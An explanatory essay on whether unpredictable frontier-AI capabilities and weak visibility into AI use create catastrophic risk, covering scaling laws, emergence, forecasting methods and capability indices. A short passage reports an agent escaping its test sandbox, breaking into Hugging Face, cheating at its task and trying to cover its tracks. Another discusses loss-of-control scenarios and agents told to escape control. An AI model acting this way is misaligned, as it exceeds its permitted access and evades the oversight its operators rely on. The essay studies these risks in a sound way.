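# Unpredictable AI capabilities and limited visibility into AI use as a possible catastrophic risk

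## What is the worry, and what would have to be true for it to be right?

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Their developers admit that they cannot predict everything a new model will be able to do. Once a model is in use, companies, governments and the public have only partial knowledge of who uses it and for what. Some researchers and officials think these two gaps together create a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting damage to society. Others accept that the gaps exist but doubt that they would cause harm on that scale.

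### Making and distributing a frontier model

In pretraining, the first stage of development, engineers feed billions or trillions of examples, most of them text, to a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turns an input into an output. The network's task is to predict the next word. Its first predictions are random. After each mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable, and this continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody writes instructions for translation, chemistry or programming into the network. It develops these skills because they help it predict the text. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers specify the behaviour. AI developers "merely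 specify a learning process", and the result is hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to ideas a person can read.

A second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Human raters supply the scores when the aim is a helpful answer. For mathematics and code, an automatic checker can score outputs by testing whether the answer is right or the program runs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that recent gains have come increasingly from this stage, and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, rather than from larger models alone.

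Developers then connect the model to other software. Some of this software filters harmful requests, and some, known as scaffolding, lets the model plan, browse the web and run programs, which makes it an "agent". The same weights can do more with better scaffolding, so what a model can do can grow after training ends. A capability is therefore anything a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well, even if no one has seen it done yet.

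Most people use a model through the developer's own app. Businesses pay to have their software send requests to the developer's servers through an interface called an API. Many of these businesses sell products built on the model, so a customer-service chatbot on one firm's website may run on another firm's model, which puts its users a step further from the developer. Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall it.

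The remaining route is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them, and Bengio and colleagues say outsiders know especially little about this use. Safeguards may also be weaker there. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, two research fellows who have written papers with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think companies have often not switched on safeguards for internal use. A company can also release a model to a limited group before the public. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities, and released it to the public on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026).

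### Where the worry comes from

The worry took much of its present form from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper points out that a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and size, yet its performance on a particular task can jump. GPT-3, for instance, added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time in versions below 6 billion parameters and 80% of the time at 175 billion. The paper compares this to knowing that July will be warmer than January without knowing what the weather will be on Tuesday. A company can be fairly sure that a larger investment will produce a better model overall, so it invests without knowing which abilities the model will gain.

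Their other argument concerns models that already exist. People can ask a model anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody happens to try it. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any subject. Ganguli and colleagues also tested their own models on predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use that nobody had designed the models for and that the researchers thought illegitimate. Using records from Broward County, Florida, they found that their largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring tool. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white ones, a worse ratio than COMPAS's. The experiment is decent evidence that models can have harmful uses their developers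 never thought to test, but poor evidence of sudden jumps, because accuracy and bias both rose fairly gradually with model size.

A year later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used this observation to argue for regulation. The group that wrote it included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They called it the "unexpected capabilities problem" and described two others, the difficulty of stopping people from misusing a deployed model and the speed with which models spread through publication, imitation or theft. The paper is useful because it explains how these problems interact. A company cannot design a safeguard against an ability it has not noticed, and it may learn that it should have kept a model's weights private only after publishing them. The paper quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "you have to deploy it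 to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of 2023 had capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale. They were concerned about the next generations, and wanted regulators to be able to see how models were being developed before those arrived.

The UK government's discussion paper for Bletchley covered both gaps. It described current capabilities as impressive and said they "may be greater than we have been able to assess". It also said that a developer who offers access through an API can monitor use and withdraw the service, but that private use, especially of openly released models, "would likely remain undetected". The paper was not a statement of policy, and it noted that many experts thought the worst outcomes very unlikely.

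Governments at that summit also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Two of the report's terms have become standard. The "evaluation gap" is the failure of pre-release tests to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in the world. The "evidence dilemma" is that governments may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but the harm may come first if they wait for proof. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, is blunter. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities, and it adds that governments that wait for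 clear evidence may get it too late to act.

The agreement among so many official documents is weaker support than it looks, because a fairly small circle of people worked on them. Bengio reviewed the British paper, chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Anderljung was among the informal reviewers of the report's 2026 edition. The agreement shows that the worry has become respectable, but whether it is right depends on the evidence for each of its steps.

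### The argument in four claims

Taken apart, the worry consists of these claims:

1. Developers cannot predict, before they train a model, what it will be able to do.
2. Tests of the finished model do not reveal everything it can do.
3. Much of the use of these models takes place out of sight of the companies, of governments or of the public.
4. Together, these facts make a catastrophe materially more likely.

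Scaling laws are formulas that forecast a model's average error in predicting text, and they do this well. The claim that AI is unpredictable therefore has to be about particular abilities, especially dangerous ones. It would count against the claim if developers wrote down forecasts for named tasks, such as finding software flaws, before training, and the results repeatedly fell within the stated margin. Explanations fitted after the results were known would not count. The claim would also be weaker if the well-known jumps in ability turned out to come from the way researchers score the tasks. Finally, the claim could be true but harmless if each model is only a small step beyond the last, because a developer could then miss every exact forecast without ever facing a large surprise.

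The claim that testing cannot rule out a hazardous ability rests on logic. *AI governance challenges part 1*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, illustrates it with lying. One lie in a hundred tests shows that a model can lie, but a hundred tests without a lie show only that it did not lie in those situations. Read strictly, the claim cannot be false, because no finite set of tests covers everything people might ask. The more useful question is whether the tests miss anything that matters. The best evidence that they don't would be a track record across several models in which users worked on each for a year, with clever prompts and better tools, and found no hazardous ability beyond those the developer recorded before release. That would make the remaining uncertainty look tolerable.

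Only cases where tests underestimated a model support the claim that models have hidden capabilities. Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" for errors in both directions, and one of the most common is that tests overstate what a model can do in practice. A model that passes a medical examination and then gives unsafe advice to patients is a real problem, but it isn't evidence of hidden capabilities.

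How much AI use is visible depends on who is looking. A company may have complete records of conversations that no government has seen, and there may be no records of what a downloaded model does on a private computer. Evidence against the worry would have to cover each of these ways of using a model. It might show that the most capable models run only on company servers, where the companies' monitoring catches serious abuse, or that the models running unmonitored are too weak to matter. A large volume of unseen use proves little by itself, because most of it is presumably people drafting letters and fixing code.

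The last claim matters most and is easy to misread. It is that catastrophe is more likely than it would be if developers understood equally capable models and could see how they were used. The broader claim that powerful AI is dangerous may be true, but it is a separate one. Closing the gaps in developers' knowledge would prevent little if all the plausible routes to mass harm depend on abilities they already know about. It would also prevent little if an attacker's main obstacle is physical, such as obtaining and handling a pathogen, and remains no matter what the model can do.

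Prediction, testing and monitoring of use can partly make up for one another's failures. A developer who fails to predict an ability but finds it in testing has mainly lost time to prepare, unless someone steals the model or the company deploys it before testing is finished. If testing also misses the ability, the company may still notice the first customers who exploit it. The dangerous case is when all three safeguards fail for the same ability and that ability could do great harm. The argument therefore needs evidence that these failures happen together, not just that each happens somewhere.

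### Misuse, and harm without a malicious user

Speaking for the UN panel in July 2026, Bengio said that science cannot currently rule out that increasingly capable AI will do catastrophic damage, either on its own or in the hands of people who mean harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) carries his statement in full. The fourth claim needs one argument for AI causing the damage on its own and another for people using it to do harm.

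In misuse, a person deliberately uses a model to help do harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. If the developer has missed an ability, the attacker doesn't know about it at first either. The developer's ignorance matters only if the attacker finds the ability first or exploits it before the developer catches up. That could happen because there are many inventive users, but the developer has had the model for longer and knows it better. For misuse, visibility into use means knowing who the customers are and what they ask for. A company has some of this visibility when the model runs on its own servers, but loses it when someone downloads an open-weight model.

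A model acting on its own can cause harm without an attacker, by using an ability during an ordinary task before anyone has noticed that the ability exists. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. One expert quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026) objected to calling the agent "rogue", arguing that it had simply cheated at the task it was set. The UN panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident. According to Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, the incident showed that agents with a seemingly harmless task can adopt dangerous intermediate goals and try to cover their tracks.

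The extreme case, far beyond a break-in, is what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require systems to have the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, and they described experts as divided between those who find such scenarios implausible and those who consider even human extinction possible. The gap in knowledge is wider for this risk than for misuse, because a developer has to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Checks on customers do little to help, so someone has to watch the model's own actions. Internal deployment becomes one of the most important places to look, although it is a minor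 channel for misuse by outsiders.

Some cases belong to both branches. A person might instruct an agent to escape control, out of malice or a conviction that AI systems should be free of human restrictions. To stop this, a company would have to recognise the user and monitor the agent, and no company can do either if the agent runs on downloaded weights.

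## Can developers predict what a model will be able to do before they train it?

Developers can forecast a new model's average error in predicting text, often quite accurately. They can also forecast some test scores if smaller models already sometimes succeed at the test. There is much less evidence that they can forecast abilities that smaller models lack altogether, which are the ones people worry about most.

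### Forecasting the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large body of text. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, and a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 10%.

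The standard scaling law for forecasting this loss comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the network's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates that depend on the exponents a and b.

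Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, a and b from experiments, because no theory gives their values. They train many small models, record each one's loss and have a computer search for the constants that best fit all the results. They then put the N and D of a much larger model into the formula and predict its loss before they train it.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contains such a fit for C4, a large collection of web pages. E is 1.869, A is 521, B is 1,488 and both exponents are 0.3527. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text should have a loss of 1.869 + 0.349 + 0.347, or about 2.57. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the sum is 1.869 + 0.078 + 0.077, or about 2.02. The larger model takes about 4,900 times as much computing to train, and it typically gives the right token a probability of about 13%, compared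 with about 8% for the smaller one. A company can use these figures to plan a budget, but not to tell whether the larger model will be able to write working malware.

Even forecasts of loss become less accurate as they extend to larger training runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and compared its forecasts with the results of larger ones. The formula did worse as the gap in compute between the smaller and larger runs widened, and the paper concluded that it was "not a great predictive model". The researchers were proposing an alternative, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses, but one would expect this pattern from a curve extended far beyond its data.

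Developers can improve their forecasts by testing more combinations of training settings on small models. Engineers choose these settings before each run, including how strongly a mistake changes the weights, and small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and used it to forecast the loss of models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Testing this many combinations is practical because a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

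The study's forecasts worked across roughly a tenfold increase in size. Beyond that range, curves fitted to different samples of the same kind of run gave very different predictions, mainly because each sample produced a different value for E. The largest model in these experiments had about 1/650 as many parameters as GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion. Although the study is good evidence that small experiments can reveal a scaling law, it only weakly supports conclusions about how well anyone can use them to forecast a frontier model.

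### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts for GPT-4, a frontier model when it was released. To predict the model's final loss, OpenAI used the law L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computing used in training. It fitted the law to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing and tested the forecast on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training text. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at partial results, and it was very close to the final loss.

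OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's ability to write short Python programs, measured by how often it would pass a set of exercises called HumanEval. The company based its forecasts on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It registered them before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before training started. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group, which it published as a graph, was very accurate. The others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

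OpenAI recorded this forecast of a specific skill before it had the result, which is evidence against any claim that abilities are simply unpredictable. But it used only exercises that every model in the comparison could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a success rate of zero gives no curve to extend. The method therefore works for abilities that small models already have in a weak form, but developers cannot use it to predict whether the next model will be the first to do something.

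OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities "remain hard to predict". Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible without being swayed by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on the test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped others would do the same.

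### Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a tiny share of that text involves a specialised skill such as finding software flaws. A model can therefore get much better at the skill while its loss hardly changes.

Test scores also depend on things that the loss doesn't measure. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem in multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong answer 1%, with the rest spread over words that are not among the options. A larger model gives the right answer 4% and the wrong one 5%. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer but picks the wrong one. Forecasting the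 score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

They measured the effect in five families of models with 70 million to 13 billion parameters. On a test of school science, the probability of the right answer rose closely with computing power for about 90% of the questions (a correlation above 0.75). When they compared the right answer with the wrong options, that share fell to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the link further. Other tests showed similar patterns. They thought researchers might also find scaling laws for wrong answers, which could make this particular obstacle temporary.

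A model's score on a specific task often doesn't follow a simple curve as the model is scaled up. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that scores followed a simple curve as pretraining loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small differences between experiments also affected the results. Of ten tasks that two research groups had both used, three showed different trends for each group. On a set of common-sense questions, one group's models improved steadily while the other's went up and down, and one difference between the experiments was the number of answers the models had to choose from.

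It is easy to read too much into the 39% figure, since some tasks may look unpredictable only because the models tested are too weak or too similar. For example, a set of yes-or-no reading questions showed no trend among models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters, but did show one among the other group's models, which covered a wider range of loss. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and thought that better methods might help. Gadre and colleagues had found that average performance over dozens of tasks is easier to forecast than performance on any one of them, but an average does not help an official who wants to know about one ability, such as designing a pathogen.

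### Sudden abilities and the "mirage" reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed close to chance as models grew, then rose well above it. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Their examples include GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition and its success at adding four- or five-digit numbers, which only the 175-billion-parameter version could do. Asking a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, which is now routine, didn't help until models reached roughly 100 billion parameters.

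One of their cases shows how such a pattern can mislead experts. The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. That was a reasonable reading of the results, but more scale turned out to be enough. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

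Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Quanta Magazine reported that when they gave GPT-3 credit for each correct digit in an addition problem, instead of only for a perfect answer, its performance improved gradually with model size.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. For a 100-token answer, the probability is p^100.

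| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect 10-token answer | Chance of a perfect 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.1% | practically zero |
| 0.8 | about 11% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | about 35% | about 0.003% |
| 0.99 | about 90% | about 37% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 is a large gain in skill, but on a short test it may look like going from nothing to very little, while going from 0.8 to 0.99 looks like a breakthrough. A small test adds to the illusion, because a model with a success rate of 0.1% will probably score zero on 100 questions.

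The choice of questions can also create jumps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a test mixing easy and hard questions can show a threshold even when progress within each group is smoother. It recommends checking whether a supposed jump remains when the scoring rule, the questions and the prompt are changed, and whether anyone can find a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

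### How much the reply explains

The reply accounts well for arithmetic and other tasks with long exact answers. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated it, warning that exact marking could hide gradual improvement. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving even in models whose scores were still near chance. But many of their other cases were classification tasks, where the model only picks a label and there is no long answer to get partly right. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025), the analysis by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also left 8% of the most jump-prone tasks in one large collection still looking emergent.

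A smoother score does not always restore predictability. Rylan Schaeffer, lead author of the mirage paper, also led the 2024 study of multiple-choice tests, which tried the Brier score, a continuous measure that gives partial credit for confidence in the right answer. Using it did little to restore the link between scores and computing. The wrong options had already weakened that link, because they enter the calculation before any pass mark is applied.

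The all-or-nothing score is often the right one for judging danger. An attacker who wants to break into a computer needs a program that works, and gets little from one that is 95% correct. If success requires a long chain of correct steps, a small improvement in underlying skill may take the model from useless to useful, which is a real change whatever caused the jump on the graph.

The mirage argument suggests that a developer might be able to predict when a model will reach a useful level by measuring its chance of getting each step right. But the prediction would have to be very precise. In a task of 1,000 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 99.8% of the time finishes without error in about 14% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.95% of the time does so in about 61%. Real tasks usually allow some mistakes, since an agent can notice one and try again, but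 then the developer also has to forecast how well the agent recovers. The developer also has to know which task to break into steps.

### Identical recipes, different abilities

Chance also makes forecasting harder. A network starts training with random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Most researchers train only one model of each size, so they never find out how a model with a different seed would have turned out.

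Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of very small models to add numbers, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but anyone who trained only one model per size could have seen a sudden leap when a run happened to land in the successful group. The two groups remained when the researchers switched to a continuous score, the loss on the token that the model predicted worst, so the original scoring method had not created them.

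They found a similar split in language models from the Qwen2.5 family. Retraining these models from scratch 80 times would have been too expensive, so they replaced the final layers with random weights 80 times and trained each version on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, while others reached or passed the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or higher. The failing versions had mostly not learned the basic skill of answering in multiple-choice format.

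Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model when it gains an ability. They used Pythia, a family of models with many published training snapshots, and compared ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The point in training at which models learned the task varied between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

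The ability appeared during a short stretch of training, when several "attention heads" (parts of the network that pick out which earlier tokens to use) began to focus on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied these attention patterns into a snapshot of the model from just before the change, most of the ability appeared there too. This is good evidence that at least some jumps reflect a real change in the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion, reporting abrupt changes that occur at the same time in several continuous measures, such as the variety of words a model uses.

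It is unclear how much this matters for frontier models. The largest model in these seed experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and larger models learned each task more reliably. Luck probably plays little part in abilities that are easy for a model of a given size. It may still matter for abilities at the edge of what the model can learn, so forecasts of those abilities should be probabilities. A company that can afford only one full training run cannot see how the results would have varied with other seeds.

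### Better ways to forecast

Pretraining loss may be a better guide to abilities than the irregular results suggest. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that when models train on the same data, those with equal loss have equal abilities, even if they differ in size, training settings or network design. Lourie and colleagues (2026) relied on this finding and saw the same pattern in their own models of up to 134 million parameters, on a few tests easy enough for models that small. If the pattern also holds for frontier models, a company that forecasts a new model's loss can look at an earlier model with the same loss to see what the new one will be able to do. Governments could also use loss to set limits on development.

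The rule helps least with new frontier models, where people need it most, because these models often reach a loss that no earlier model has reached. Lourie and colleagues acknowledged that models with equal loss can have equal abilities even when no one can predict what those abilities will be. Companies also change their training data between model generations, which breaks the correspondence between loss and abilities. There may be exceptions even when the data stay the same. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the training losses of the 80 versions formed a single cluster, but their exam scores formed two.

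Another approach predicts finished models' test scores directly from the amount of computing used in pretraining. Unlike a forecast of pretraining loss, it includes the effects of post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, gathered results for thousands of models, mostly open-weight ones, from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining computing, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of finished models exceed. They fitted this boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. On four of six tests, the share of later models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

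On difficult mathematics, the boundary kept rising as developers learned to get more from the same amount of computing. Forecasts of hacking ability could have the same problem because programming, like mathematics, suits training in which a computer checks the answers. Zhang and colleagues noted that a new training recipe could shift any of the boundaries. They also tested each boundary only within the range of computing that the earlier models had covered, so their result supports forecasts about later models in that range but doesn't show how well the method would work for a model larger than any before it.

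A third group of researchers has tried to detect an ability before a model can use it successfully. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model predicted each successive token in worked solutions to hard problems. A model that cannot solve a problem by itself may still find the crucial steps probable once it sees them, so this measurement gives information about its ability even when its ordinary score is zero. The researchers combined many such measurements to rank 18 models of 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.36 when the models were ranked by their loss on ordinary web text.

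They also used the measurements to forecast scores later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in computing, with about half the error of existing methods. This is probably the most practical of the new techniques, but 18-fold is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. The method also needs worked solutions, so a developer would have to think of a dangerous task and then obtain a good example of how to carry it out.

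The most precise forecasts concern the smallest models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 models with only two layers (GPT-3 had 96) on an artificial language and recorded when each learned to copy a repeated pattern. This ability depends on a simpler mechanism, an attention head that attends to the previous token. The head formed about 975 training steps (roughly 15% of the run) before the ability appeared, and when it formed predicted almost perfectly which models would learn early and which late. Howe then applied the same forecasting rule, unchanged, to two sets of ten new models with a different design or a different language. The ability appeared within the forecast window in 19 of the 20.

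Howe also tried to make the rule fail. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the warning sign appeared in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning to copy. These false alarms disappeared when Howe also required a slight improvement in copying itself. In published snapshots of larger models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, the head again tended to form before the ability did.

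These results show that an ability can appear abruptly and still be predictable. However, Howe's warning comes during training, which would give a company time to pause and prepare but would be too late to inform the decision to start. It also works only for an ability that researchers have already named and whose inner workings they understand. Copying a pattern depends on a couple of known mechanisms, but planning a cyberattack presumably depends on a great many, and a developer would need to know which ones to monitor.

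## Have recent models surprised the people who made them?

Outsiders had drawn trend lines through earlier test scores, so they could see which frontier models of 2025 and 2026 departed from the trend. Those that did were months ahead of it, mostly in abilities that researchers were already measuring. This is a milder kind of surprise than the one people fear most, but it can still leave too little time to prepare.

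### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. It reveals little about a model that fails or solves almost all of them, so it stays useful for only a few generations of models. Companies also report results on different benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. A capability index avoids both problems by combining many benchmarks into a single score. The best-documented index is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI.

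Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model two units above that level scores 88% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

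Nobody knows the models' capabilities or the tests' difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce a large collection of published scores. Two models that never took the same test can still receive comparable scores, as long as other models link their tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results for convenience, which changes GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150.

### How well the trend has predicted new models

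The best scores have risen at a fairly steady rate, except for a speedup in 2024. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the top score began to rise 90% faster that April, going from 8 points a year to roughly 15. The speedup came at about the time of the first reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

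In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025, then also began to improve about twice as fast. Many people credit the later change to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Under either explanation, forecasters can use a trend line to predict progress while a company keeps improving a familiar method, but not to predict when the company will find a better one.

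Results for individual models fit that pattern. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, whose scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. It fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, announced in April 2026, scored 1 point above the line, within the margin of error. Claude Mythos Preview, announced nine days earlier, scored 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate.

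Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable's score was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, but cautioned that it was only one data point. Their caution was justified, because the five-point gain equals about four months of progress at 15 points a year, and the scores are uncertain by a similar amount. For example, Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4.

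### A scale without a natural unit

A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone whether one model was a bigger step than another. The index's formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to 95% because it uses an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI adopted that curve by convention, and other curves fit the data about as well.

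A gain of a few percentage points on the index could change little in one field and transform another, because its practical value depends on the task. An autopilot that is right 95% of the time is useless, and nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs would be valuable even if it succeeded once in a hundred attempts.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve affects the details more than the broad picture, and worries more about the benchmarks. People write new benchmarks to separate the best current models, so the benchmarks change as the models do. If newer benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty than older ones, progress could look steadier, faster or slower than it was. The formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, which is doubtful. The 2024 acceleration also appears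 in measurements of time horizon (the length of task a model can complete), but Lewis suggests it may partly reflect a flaw common to both measures.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an update in November 2026 on abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

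Converting a jump into months does not solve the problem, because calling a record-breaking model seven months early means extending a line beyond every earlier score and assuming it would have stayed straight. The ranking of the models is much more reliable. If one model beats another on many different tests, it is probably better at whatever they test, even if nobody can say by how much. The case that Mythos Preview was a large advance therefore depends less on its position on a graph than on what it could do that earlier models could not.

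### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could secure their software first. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos*, a summary of Anthropic's documents on the model, it also reached the top of existing hacking tests, so they could no longer measure its ability.

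The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text, and greater improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

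*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) separately reviewed the public evidence on two skills an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw in a program, and the second is building an exploit, which uses that flaw to make the program do something it should not. Anthropic had reported a leap in both.

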